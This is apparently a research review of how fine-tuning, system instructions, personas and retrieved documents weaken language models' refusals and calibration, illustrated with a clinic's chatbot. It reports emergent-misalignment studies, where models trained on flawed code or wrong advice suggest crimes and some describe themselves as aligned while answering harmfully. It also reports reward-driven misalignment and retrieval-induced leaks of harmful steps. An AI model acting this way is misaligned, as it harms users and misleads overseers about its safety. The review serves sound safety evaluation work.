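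Training on wrong answers carries a separate risk from training on the correct or ordinary answers discussed so far. Early in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code after it was trained on computer code with hidden security flaws. They called this emergent misalignment. It goes beyond weakened refusals because the model makes harmful suggestions even in reply to innocent questions.

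*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) showed that training on bad advice can also make a model broadly misaligned. The researchers generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers to each. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on wrong answers from any of the fields, but not after training on correct ones. One version trained only on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for ways to make money quickly. Subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than obviously wrong ones, and would also be harder for a busy clinic to spot in its training data.

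The researchers repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse, and it became misaligned to a similar degree, so losing refusals can't be the cause. The model showed mild misalignment even when only 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong. For the clinic, that would be 100 of 400 letters, far more than a few outdated leaflets would produce. The researchers warn that 25% is not a safe lower limit, and an internal warning sign already rose at 5%.

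Reinforcement learning can also make a model misaligned, as happened with OpenAI's o3-mini when a grader rewarded wrong answers. Microsoft's tuning service offers business users this kind of training, so a badly written grader could cause the same problem even if the training data contains no wrong answers.

According to OpenAI, models learn many characters from their original training text, some of them unpleasant, and training on wrong answers brings those out. The researchers found an internal pattern that was most active on villains' speech. Strengthening it made an ordinary GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the damaged versions behave better. OpenAI's follow-up paper, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, reports that other patterns had weakened in the damaged models and that restoring some of them also helped.

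In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) think the talk of characters is misleading. They found that the closer a question is to the training data in the original model's internal representation, the more harmful the trained model's answer tends to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. Telling a model to play an evil character produces no such pattern. The format of the data mattered here too, since rewriting the same content from advice to code, or the reverse, cut misbehavior by 52.5% on average.

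If they are right, a model that a clinic trains on bad advice is most likely to give harmful answers to patients, because their questions resemble the letters in the training file.

Ordinary builders may seldom run into this. A language model wrote the wrong answers used in OpenAI's main experiments. When the researchers trained on text written by people, they saw broad misalignment only if the trained model had also become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found that web documents about villains and domination did not reliably cause broad misalignment, but question-and-answer pairs that a model had generated from the same documents did. The pairs differ from the documents in both format and authorship, so either could explain the result. A receptionist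 who has only 50 usable letters and asks a chatbot to write 350 more would be moving toward the riskier kind of data in both respects.

Models also differ greatly in how easily fine-tuning misaligns them. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained 12 open-weight models on insecure code and subtracted the harm caused by training on secure code. Only two models became misaligned with both of the seeds tried, and these were among the largest, with 235 and 671 billion weights. Other researchers have misaligned smaller models, with 14 billion weights, by training them on bad advice instead of code. In most of the affected runs, stopping training earlier would have avoided the misalignment.

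Asking an assistant whether it is safe does not replace testing it. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on six kinds of bad data, including wrong medical advice. Some of the models gave harmful answers but described themselves as aligned.

### How much of this applies to current models

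These results may not matter much to a clinic, since most builders want a model to do one job. Cao and colleagues trained 48 LoRA versions on task-style data, and 45 kept their refusals intact. Gentle training settings also help. When Guo and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 100 Alpaca examples with LoRA, unsafe answers fell from 6.2% to 2.4%.

The alarming figures came from much harsher training. Full fine-tuning on 100 examples lowered Llama's score on a four-choice general-knowledge test from 69% to 55%. After 5,000 examples it scored 28%, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing. A builder would notice that the assistant had become useless long before a patient asked it for anything dangerous.

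Harmful compliance may also sound worse than it is. Cao and colleagues' judges counted any real attempt to fulfill a request, even a partial one with a warning, and they read only the opening of each answer. One request was for tools that collect email addresses. A 22-point rise in harmful compliance doesn't mean that 22 more answers in every 100 would help a criminal.

These points are fair, but the problem remains. The judges used the same standard before and after training, so a rise of that size still means the model became much more likely to answer. Models don't always lose ability when their refusals weaken. With LoRA and 5,000 examples, Llama still scored 65% on the knowledge test but gave unsafe answers to 45% of the harmful requests. That assistant would seem to work well. The tool's designer also mostly decides whether a builder gets gentle settings.

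The objection that larger models may be less affected is harder to answer. Most of the tests with harmless data use open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion weights, and the GPT-3.5 Turbo model that Qi and colleagues tested is now more than three years old. After fine-tuning on instruction-style data, the 8-billion-weight Qwen model complied with 23% to 34% of harmful requests, and the 32-billion-weight one with 13% to 22%. This trend may continue until the largest models are hardly affected, but three models from one family, all trained with the same settings, are weak evidence for that. Fine-tuning on insecure code affected the largest models most.

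Measuring how far ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals requires tests on current frontier models, and the vendors are best placed to run them because they hold the weights. They would fine-tune each model at their own service's default settings on files from real builders, such as a clinic's letters. For comparison, they would also fine-tune it on equal amounts of data from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and from a narrow task. They would repeat the training for each dataset at several sizes, from about 100 to 5,000 examples, and with several random seeds.

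The list of harmful requests would have to be long, because the rises may be small. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 1% to 3%, a tester needs about 770 requests for each model. The tester would also need to measure over-refusal and have people check some of the judge's labels.

If the builders' files raised harmful compliance by less than two points with every seed, weakened refusals would no longer be much of a reason to keep fine-tuning away from non-experts. If those files did as much damage as Alpaca does to small models, no vendor could responsibly release a model trained on a customer's letters without testing it first. If Alpaca did damage but the builders' files did not, researchers would have spent three years testing data that doesn't represent what builders use.

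## Whether instructions and uploaded documents weaken refusals too

Withholding fine-tuning protects builders only to the extent that instructions and documents do less damage than fine-tuning does. In the comparison of custom GPTs with their base model, customization added about three percentage points to the failure rate, which is a hint that they do. But those GPTs combined instructions, files and outside connections, so we can't tell from the comparison how much each contributed. Other researchers have varied the instructions or the documents separately.

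### Two reasons a refusal rate can fall

Suppose the receptionist rewrites her instructions and the assistant then refuses fewer harmful requests. It may still tell harmful requests from harmless ones as well as before, but need stronger signs of harm before it refuses. It will then also refuse fewer harmless requests, and a stricter instruction should restore the old balance. Or it may have become worse at telling the two apart, in which case a stricter instruction would bring back the refusals only by making it refuse more patients' harmless requests than it did before the rewrite.

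Signal detection theory, which grew out of engineers' work on radar and which psychologists later adapted to human judgments, can separate the two. Let H be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, and FA (for "false alarms") the share of harmless requests that it refuses. The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0, z(0.95) is 1.64 and z(0.05) is −1.64. Then:

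d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −(z(H) + z(FA)) / 2

The first quantity, discriminability, is 0 for a model that refuses both kinds of request equally often, and it grows as the two refusal rates move apart. Cao and colleagues calculated a similar d′ for their probe, but from the model's internal state rather than its refusals. The second quantity, the criterion, measures how much it takes to make the model refuse, so a lower criterion means the model refuses more readily.

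An invented example shows how the two can come apart:

| | Harmful requests refused (H) | Harmless requests refused (FA) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new instructions | 95% | 10% | 2.93 | −0.18 |
| After | 80% | 2% | 2.90 | 0.61 |

The assistant still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones almost exactly as well as before, but its refusal rate falls by 15 percentage points for harmful requests and 8 points for harmless ones. The receptionist will notice only the drop in refusals of harmless requests, which she will welcome.

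### The effect of 72 sets of instructions

*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* reports both measures for 13 models. The researchers wrote 72 sets of system instructions, each focused on one of eight safety priorities. These were to answer directly, refuse harmful requests, ask about unclear ones, stick to the evidence, give priority to higher-ranked instructions, treat quoted text as data, offer limited safe help, or analyze a harmful text without acting on it. The researchers wrote instructions for each priority at three levels of detail, with three wordings at each level. Ten open-weight models received the same 600 harmful and 250 harmless requests under every set. An LLM judge labeled the answers without access to the requests or the instructions.

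The researchers report each effect size as partial eta squared, which runs from 0 to 1. It is the share of the variation that a factor explains after excluding the variation explained by the other factors.

| Factor | Effect on discriminability | Effect on criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Which model | 0.914 | 0.942 |
| Kind of instruction | 0.080 | 0.286 |
| Level of detail | 0.014 (could be chance) | 0.188 |

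Instructions therefore changed how readily models refused much more than how well they told harmful requests from harmless ones. The average criterion was 0.553 under instructions to answer and 0.302 under instructions to refuse, and it was lower under instructions to refuse for all 13 models. For a model with average discriminability (about 2.37), that difference would raise refusals from 74% to 81% of harmful requests and from 4% to 7% of harmless ones.

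More detailed instructions had a similar effect. The criterion fell from 0.506 with vague instructions to 0.363 with detailed ones that also included guidance for doubtful cases.

The differences between models were far larger. Discriminability ranged from 0.98 for an open-weight DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters to 4.08 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models did not all face the same requests, so the exact ranking is unreliable, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that a builder's choice of model matters more than the wording of the instructions. The comparison of custom GPTs with their base model was consistent with this.

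The 7-point difference is not a reliable estimate of the damage a typical builder does. All the instructions in the study concerned safety, whereas most builders write about tone, format and opening hours. The nearest match to the clinic's "always give patients a direct answer" was a vague instruction such as "Focus on giving a useful answer without unnecessary hesitation." The more detailed versions told the model to answer directly only when the request was safe. "Always answer, never send people elsewhere" has no such exception, so it might do more damage than anything in the study. The main analysis also compared one kind of instruction with another and left out the runs without instructions, so the 7 points do not measure a fall from the aligned model's rate before any instructions were added.

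An answer that isn't a refusal can still be safe. The researchers counted an answer as a refusal only if the model declined outright, so asking what the user meant or offering a safe alternative did not count. Instructions to ask about unclear requests raised the share of answers that did so from 32% to 47%. Some of the answers that replaced refusals may therefore have been ones a clinic would prefer.

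The evidence is limited for the models that builders use. The researchers tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in October 2026, but to save money they based the refusal analysis on only 28 to 30 requests for each. Only eight of the 28 requests shared by all 13 models were harmful, so one changed answer moves a model's refusal rate on these by 12.5 points. One person checked the judge's labels on 105 answers from the three models and agreed with 69% of them. Most of the disagreements were about safe help, and the judge agreed on 18 of the 21 answers that the person called refusals.

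### Assistants that play a character

Builders often give an assistant a name, a personality and a manner of speaking. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) studied a strong version of this in *Persistent Personas?*. They told seven models to play each of eight fictional characters, including a vampire, the computer HAL 9000 and Michael Scott from *The Office*, and to stay in character even if a user asked whether they were an AI.

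The researchers tested how the effect of a character changes as a conversation goes on. They generated conversations of more than 100 rounds, some made up of interviews with the character and others of ordinary requests for recipes and travel plans. They cut each conversation at ten points and, at each point, sent the model a standard set of harmful requests and harmless ones that sound similar.

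At the start, models playing a character refused fewer harmful requests and more harmless ones than the same models without a character. The characters therefore made the models worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, which is a different kind of change from the one in the 13-model study. The models also became worse at following general instructions, which suggests that playing a character interferes with a model's other tasks.

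As the conversations grew longer, the models drifted out of character and refused more of the harmful requests, until they behaved much like models without a character. The researchers suggest that the accumulating conversation dilutes the character description. This drift would rarely protect users in practice, because the test conversations were longer than 99.99% of those in WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations. Most patients would see only the assistant's first few replies, when the character has the strongest effect. The same dilution could weaken a good instruction, such as one to send feverish babies to a doctor, though the study did not test this.

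The judge counted only explicit refusals, so some of the lost refusals were harmless answers. For example, a small Gemma model playing Michael Scott answered a question about sniping a politician by talking about exposing the politician's failings. Other answers were harmful. A larger Gemma model playing the vampire described ways to cause pain when asked at the start of a conversation, but refused the same request after 102 rounds.

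The gap between models with and without a character was smaller in larger models, but it remained in Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only closed model in the study. A cheerful receptionist called Rosie is a much milder character than a manipulative witch or a murderous computer. The results are best read as a warning about entertainment chatbots and a reason for other builders to describe the chatbot's job without adding a backstory.

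### The first large test of retrieval

In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models to test whether documents are safer than instructions. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering with retrieved passages. Documents such as a clinic's leaflets might seem safer because they contain facts and seldom tell the model what to do.

The researchers split English Wikipedia into about 20 million paragraphs. For each question, they used a keyword search to find the five closest paragraphs and put them in the model's input, with an instruction to use only those documents. They then compared the answers with those the same model gave without documents, using Meta's Llama Guard 2 to label each answer as safe or unsafe. They also had two models check the retrieved paragraphs, which contained no harmful answer for 94.7% of the questions.

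Eight of the eleven models became markedly less safe. Llama-3-8B went from 0.3% unsafe answers to 9.2%. Without documents it gave unsafe answers in 7 of 16 categories of risk, and with documents it did so in all 16. Dividing the results by the safety of the paragraphs shows that harmful paragraphs made things much worse, but they were too rare to explain most of the rise:

| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
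|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |

When Llama-3-8B answered with retrieval, 82% of its unsafe answers came from questions where all five retrieved paragraphs were safe. Retrieval barely changed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of unsafe answers, which works out to about 1% overall, so adding documents doesn't inevitably make a model less safe.

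Gemma-7B also appears to have held up, but it looked safe because it was bad at finding information in documents. When the researchers gave it harmless questions together with paragraphs containing the answers, it refused 22% of the questions, often responding that the paragraphs had nothing relevant.

An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers that came from safe documents and found two patterns. In some, the model put harmless information to a harmful use, such as turning a passage about police using GPS trackers into advice on escaping a pursuit. In others, the model did not follow the instruction to use only the documents and added harmful details from its own knowledge that it had left out when it had no documents.

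They suspect that both patterns have the same cause. Vendors do most of their safety training on plain requests, and a request to summarize several sources looks different. A model may treat it as a reading task and, once it has started to answer, try to be as helpful as it can. The researchers did not test this directly, but they found that a single document was enough to change a model's behavior and that more documents tended to make it worse.

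### Searching agents and safety reminders

In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found a similar drop in refusals in agents that decide when to search. They tested four small open-weight models and GPT-4o mini. On one set of harmful requests, the models refused an average of 97% without retrieval and 80% when they could search Wikipedia. On a second set, the average fell from 84% to 63%.

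The researchers then tried to fix this by adding instructions that told the agent to consider safety before it searched and to check its answer afterward. With these reminders, the Wikipedia agents refused 85% of the first set and 72% of the second. A receptionist could write such reminders herself, but they reversed less than half of the drop in refusals.

The safety of the answers fell less than the refusal rates suggest. A judge scored it from 1 to 5, and the average on the first set fell from 4.9 to 4.5. The agents must therefore have given fairly safe answers to many of the requests they no longer refused.

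Yu and colleagues conclude that the presence of retrieved text matters more than its content or amount. In their tests with a small Llama model, one document caused most of the loss of safety, and further documents added little. However, the agents also had instructions to search, fetch and summarize, which the models without retrieval lacked. The researchers suggest that these instructions might have crowded out the safety training. The comparison by An and colleagues has the same weakness, because it introduced the documents together with an instruction to rely on them. In both studies, the instructions could have caused some of the damage that appears to come from the documents.

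The type of document may also matter. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) examined agents that retrieve notes on how they completed earlier tasks. Harmless notes sometimes turned a safe response into an unsafe one, which the researchers attributed to the notes' exclusive focus on carrying out actions. A clinic's procedures handbook is more like these notes than an encyclopedia is, although it describes the staff's actions rather than the model's.

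### Separating harmful documents from long input

Retrieval changes several things at once. The input becomes longer, its subject may be dangerous, and it may contain the very answer that the user wants. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, designed a test to separate these. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write harmful questions that particular Wikipedia articles could answer. They used 346 of these questions, spread across 20 subjects from fraud to self-harm, and put each one to a model in four ways:

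- with no documents
- with the article that contains the answer
- with articles on the same subject that do not contain it
- with random articles on subjects such as birds and gardens

The researchers gave the articles directly to the model, so it could not appear safe merely because a search had missed the dangerous one. Another model checked that the related articles did not contain the answer. Random articles should weaken refusals as much as related ones if the cause is long input alone, whereas only related articles should weaken them if the cause is the subject.

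They tested five open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion weights, most of them newer than those in the 2025 study. One measure was how often the answer contained the specific harmful information that the question asked for:

| Model | No documents | Article with the answer | Related articles | Random articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
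| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Three safety judges also labeled every answer, and an answer counted as unsafe if at least two of the judges labeled it unsafe. The unsafe rates were lower than the percentages in the table but followed a similar pattern. Every model was least safe with the article that contained the answer and safest with random articles, which counts against the idea that long input alone weakens refusals.

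With related articles, Gemma, Llama and Ministral gave unsafe answers about as often as without documents, or less often. Phi's unsafe rate rose slightly but stayed very low. Only Qwen became clearly less safe. For example, it refused a question about spreading a chemical agent when it had no documents. With related articles, it replied that they didn't contain the information but then listed the steps anyway. With random articles, it replied only that they didn't contain the information.

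That answer fits the second pattern that An and colleagues described, in which documents lead a model to share knowledge it would otherwise withhold. *RAG-Safety-Bench* therefore confirms that harmless documents can weaken refusals, but it found this in only one of five models, while the earlier study found it in most. Differences in the questions may explain much of this gap. Indira Saravanan and Fraser asked for specific facts, and a model that can't find a fact in its documents has an easy reason not to answer. Many of the earlier questions asked for general instructions or persuasive text, which a model can produce without finding anything. Newer safety training may also have helped, but the two studies tested no models in common, so comparing them can't show whether it did.

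The low rates with random articles are also less reassuring than they look. Many of the refusals in that condition were for lack of information, and very few mentioned that the request was harmful. Such a refusal lasts only until someone uploads a document with the answer in it. (It also depends on the model admitting that the documents don't cover the question, when it could give a confident wrong answer instead.)

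A clinic could easily upload such a document, since a medicines guide for nurses may state which doses are dangerous and the clinic needs it to answer ordinary questions. Ministral and Qwen gave more unsafe answers about suicide and self-harm when the article contained the answer, while the other three models stayed relatively safe on those subjects. The test excluded medical advice because the researchers considered it too dependent on context.

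Their results also show that a model's safety without documents is an imperfect guide to its safety with them. An and colleagues had concluded that the safest model without retrieval would probably be the safest with it. Phi, the safest model in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, fits that rule, but Qwen does not. It was the third safest of the five without documents and the least safe with either related articles or the article containing the answer. A builder choosing a model for a document assistant should therefore compare models with the documents in place.

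The judges often disagreed about individual answers, but all showed similar overall trends. The researchers ran each test only once. They left out commercial models because sending them those questions would have broken the vendors' terms of service. The best evidence on commercial models and documents is therefore still the 2025 result for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both released in 2024.

### Is text less dangerous than fine-tuning?

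No study has run the same test on all three routes, so any comparison of their effects is rough. The existing studies used different models, requests and judges, and counted different things.

| What changed | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to answer, compared with instructions to refuse | 13 | About 7 points fewer refusals of harmful requests |
| Safe documents retrieved from Wikipedia | 11 | Median rise of 7.5 points in unsafe answers, ranging from −1.8 to +14.5 |
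| Related articles without the answer | 5 | Clear rise in unsafe answers in one model |
| An article containing the answer | 5 | Rise of 31 to 67 points in answers with the harmful information |
| LoRA fine-tuning on instruction-style data | 7 | Median rise of 15 to 22 points in harmful compliance, depending on the dataset |
| LoRA fine-tuning on task-style data | 7 | Usually within a few points of the aligned model |

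Leaving aside documents that contain the harmful answer, instructions and uploaded documents seem to weaken refusals less than fine-tuning on varied, helpful answers, but possibly more than fine-tuning on a narrow task. The closest to a direct comparison is Llama-3.1-8B, which appears in both kinds of study. Giving it related articles left it about as safe as before, while instruction-style fine-tuning made it comply with 34% to 59% of harmful requests.

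The documents with harmful answers produced the largest figures, but in those cases the model passes on something the builder gave it, and the builder can stop that by removing the file. By contrast, a model that has lost its refusals through fine-tuning may answer harmful requests on any subject, and no single file is the cause. An uploaded file can also do more harm if users couldn't easily find its contents elsewhere. Repeating a Wikipedia article gives them little that a search engine wouldn't, but a clinic's internal documents may not be public.

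The results above support a tool that leaves out fine-tuning, with some reservations. In the arithmetic for limits, t stood for the share of text-only builders who end up with a damaged assistant, and f for the share when the vendor offers everything. The results suggest that t is above zero and, for builders with varied data like the clinic's letters, probably below f. They aren't enough to estimate either number, because they measure how far refusals fell with text that researchers chose, while t and f depend on how many real builders write or upload something that weakens refusals.

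Most of these studies also tested models without the filters and hidden safety text that commercial products add. Those protections would catch some of the harmful answers, whatever had caused them.

### An experiment that would compare all three

A fair comparison would use the same material throughout. Suppose 30 organizations, such as clinics, schools and shops, each supply the instructions they would really write, the documents they would upload and a few hundred of their past replies to customers. For each organization, researchers would build eight assistants on the same aligned model, one for every combination of the three kinds of material, with the assistant that uses none of them as the baseline.

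All 240 assistants would receive the same harmful requests and an equal number of harmless ones that resemble them. About 770 of each would be enough to detect a small change in a single assistant. The harmless requests should include some that the aligned model already refuses, because otherwise FA would start so close to zero that the researchers couldn't tell a change in criterion from a loss of discriminability. They would also need versions of the assistants with irrelevant documents of the same length, and several training runs for every fine-tuned assistant.

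Without those extra versions, the test would produce about 370,000 answers for a judge to label. That is a lot, but the 13-model study collected more than 2.4 million. People would have to check a sample of the labels from each route separately, because a judge might be more likely to miss a harmful answer when it is surrounded by quotations from a handbook.

The researchers could then count how many organizations ended up with an assistant that answered more harmful requests than the baseline, say by five percentage points. The count for instructions and documents together would estimate t, and the count for all three would estimate f. The combined versions are the most realistic, because a clinic that fine-tunes a model will still write instructions for it and upload its handbook. They would also show whether the losses simply add up, or whether a careless sentence does more damage when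 fine-tuning has already weakened the model's refusals.

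## What customization does to calibration

That experiment would count only refusals, so an assistant could do perfectly in it and still confidently tell a patient the wrong dose of a medicine. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, argue that a wrong answer is far more dangerous when it shows no sign of doubt. People tend to act on answers that sound sure and double-check ones that sound hesitant, whether or not the answers are right.

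Vendors publish little about calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the reports on nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The reports included results from dozens of capability and safety tests, but none included calibration, although OpenAI had reported it for GPT-4. The tests that OpenAI and Microsoft describe for fine-tuned models don't cover calibration either.

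### Overconfidence before customization

The aligned model is usually overconfident before a builder customizes it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open-weight models before and after their vendors trained them to follow instructions. On multiple-choice questions, that training and the chat format together raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points and expected calibration error by about 16. Calibration error rose from 7% to 17% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 6% to 42% for Gemma-3-4B.

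Part of the problem is that models are more confident in an answer when it's presented as their own. The researchers showed each model a question and an answer, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The model's confidence averaged 16 to 27 points higher, depending on how they asked, when the answer appeared as its own reply than when the same answer appeared in the user's message.

A builder could check an assistant's answer without writing code by copying it into a new chat and asking how likely it is to be right. That should give a better-calibrated estimate, but it won't change the tone of the answer that patients read.

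### What fine-tuning does to confidence scores

The broadest test of fine-tuning is *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026). The researchers fine-tuned six models, with up to 14 billion weights, on translation, reading comprehension and arithmetic. They calculated 12 confidence scores for the answers, some from the probabilities of the words and some from how much repeated answers agreed. That made 216 combinations of model, task and score. For each they computed a prediction-rejection ratio:

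PRR = (A − A_random) / (A_perfect − A_random)

To get A, they discarded answers one by one, starting with those the model was least confident in, and tracked the average quality of the rest. A is the area under that curve, and the other two terms are the corresponding areas when answers are discarded at random and when the worst are discarded first. A PRR of 1 means confidence ranks the answers perfectly. PRR doesn't measure calibration in the strict sense, since adding 20 points to every confidence would leave it unchanged.

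After fine-tuning, the ratio was worse in 112 combinations (statistically significant in 43) and better in 104 (statistically significant in 47). One more pass through the training data could lower the ratio by as much as 0.29. Varying the number of training examples from 100 to 2,000 made a significant difference in 31 combinations, but in 13 when the researchers kept the number of training steps the same.

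The researchers conclude that fine-tuning moves these scores unpredictably, but the even split between gains and losses may come from how they counted. Average word probability is high when a model is sure, while average entropy is high when it is unsure. The published changes in these two scores are near mirror images for every model and task, such as +0.626 and −0.638 for one model on reading comprehension. This would happen if the researchers had not reversed the sign of the entropy score, so that a gain in one score counted as a loss in the other. In most cases, five of the 12 scores moved one way and seven the other, which would produce an even split whatever fine-tuning did. By average word probability alone, the ranking improved in 13 of the 18 pairings of model and task.

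More important for the clinic, further training after the first pass in the same experiments raised word probabilities on most answers, whether or not the answers had improved. For Llama-3.1-8B on reading comprehension, confidence rose while quality fell on 51% of the test answers, and the reverse happened on only 12%. Overconfident changes outnumbered underconfident ones in 13 of the 18 pairings. A model can therefore get better at ranking its answers while becoming overconfident in nearly all of them.

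Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, measured stated confidence, which is closer to what a user would see. They trained a Qwen model with 4 billion weights on the lives of 200 invented authors, then asked it unrelated questions about common misconceptions and had it give its confidence from 0 to 100. Its Brier score rose (worsened) by 14.7 points out of 100. With LoRA, which takes less compute, the score rose by 14.9 points, so LoRA gave no protection.

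The Brier score also rises when a model is simply wrong more often, and this one's accuracy on the misconception questions had fallen by 13.9 points. Suppose that it always states the same confidence c and is right a fraction a of the time. Then

Brier = a(1 − c)² + (1 − a)c²

and a fall of Δ in accuracy raises the score by Δ(2c − 1). If c is 90%, the lost accuracy alone adds 0.139 × 0.8, or about 11 points. Most of the damage could therefore be a model that knows less and sounds exactly as sure as before.

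Prashant and colleagues also tried a training method that sets the step size in proportion to 1/√L, where L is the current training loss, so steps are smaller when the model fits the examples badly. The model learned the invented authors just as well and lost only 2.6 points of accuracy on the misconception questions, but its Brier score still rose by 9.1 points. By the same arithmetic, lost accuracy would explain only about 2 of those points, so preserving a model's knowledge evidently doesn't preserve its calibration.

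These figures are for a small model on facts it could not have seen, and the researchers found less damage to factual accuracy on the other two tasks they tried. But the clinic's letters, like the invented authors, involve facts no model has learned, such as the clinic's prices and the names of its nurses.

### Training on facts the model doesn't know

Researchers had long suspected that customization harms calibration by training models on unfamiliar facts. A model rewarded for producing an answer it has no way of knowing might learn to assert things without a basis.

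Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, ran the first controlled test, on Google's PaLM 2. They asked the model each of a large set of factual questions many times and classed a fact as unknown if it never gave the right answer. Then they built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, and as it learned them, it did worse on other questions. A simple formula fitted the results well:

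accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K is the fraction of the training set made up of known facts the model has learned to answer, and U is the same fraction for unknown facts. In the most extreme case, the researchers trained only on unknown facts. When they stopped early, the model still answered 95.6% of the test questions it had originally known best, but after 50 passes it answered 55.8%.

Stopping training early thus avoids most of the harm, but someone has to know when to stop. Gekhman and colleagues used a separate set of questions to decide this, but a clinic with 400 letters may not think to set any aside for testing.

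Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, doubt that a habit of asserting is the main cause. They repeated the experiment on newer open-weight models and found a similar loss, about 15 points on facts the model used to know. They reasoned that if the model were picking up a habit, training on any unknown fact should produce it. So they invented places and assigned them to countries. Some had names like real ones ("Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee".

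The model learned both kinds completely, but they had very different effects on its knowledge of real places. Ten thousand name-like places cost it 10.3 points of accuracy, and ten thousand codes cost 2.1. With a million places, the losses were 39 points for names and at most 4 for codes. The researchers explain this by overlap. In their simplified account, learning a new fact changes the model's score for an old one by an amount proportional to

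η × (k_new · k_old)

where η is the step size and the k's are the lists of numbers with which the model represents the two subjects. Bergadena's list resembles Milan's, so teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes Milan toward Greece.

This is strong evidence about facts the model once knew, but not about facts it never knew, because Kaplan and colleagues tested only questions the model had answered correctly before training. A patient asking about the clinic's newest vaccine may well be asking about something the model never knew, and the older explanation holds up better for such questions.

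In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) took a Qwen model that had not yet been trained to follow instructions and trained it on 3,468 ordinary conversations. When asked for biographies of 500 people, the model declined only 4, and Wikipedia supported 36% of the checkable claims in the rest. The researchers then edited the training answers, removing every claim that the original model could not reliably recall and replacing some answers with refusals. The model trained on the edited set declined 252 biographies, and Wikipedia supported 56% of the checkable claims in the rest.

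Those added refusals could explain the change by themselves. In a further test, the researchers therefore kept the refusals and prompts the same and varied only how many of the remaining claims the model already knew:

| Training claims the model knew | Biographies declined, out of 500 | Claims with support in the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

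All three versions learned from the same 302 refusals. Mixing in unknown claims nearly eliminated the refusals' effect, which is hard to explain unless training on such claims encourages guessing.

The caution made the model less useful. In the main experiment, the number of supported claims fell by about half, from 5,061 to 2,561, and the model declined 30 of 541 unrelated requests, mostly for creative writing. If a clinic's assistant said "I don't know" to half of their questions, patients would soon go back to phoning the clinic.

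Kaplan and colleagues cut the 15-point loss to about 2 by penalizing the model whenever its answers drifted from those of an earlier copy, and the model still learned the new facts. LoRA did much worse. But the simplest precaution for a clinic is to leave its facts out of the training data. Becker and colleagues consider fine-tuning a poor way to teach a model facts and retrieval a better one.

### When the documents don't contain the answer

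Retrieval helps only if the model recognizes when the retrieved passages don't contain enough to answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls passages sufficient if someone could work out a plausible answer from them. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to tell which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The researchers used Gemini 1.5 Pro to sort the questions in three standard tests by this definition, then compared how models did with and without sufficient passages. Gemini applied the definition with 93% accuracy on a hand-labeled set.

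The strongest models of the time (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5) did very well when the passages were sufficient. When the passages were insufficient, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. But they were still right in 35% to 62% of these cases, partly because of what they already knew, so requiring the assistant to abstain whenever the passages are insufficient would discard many correct answers.

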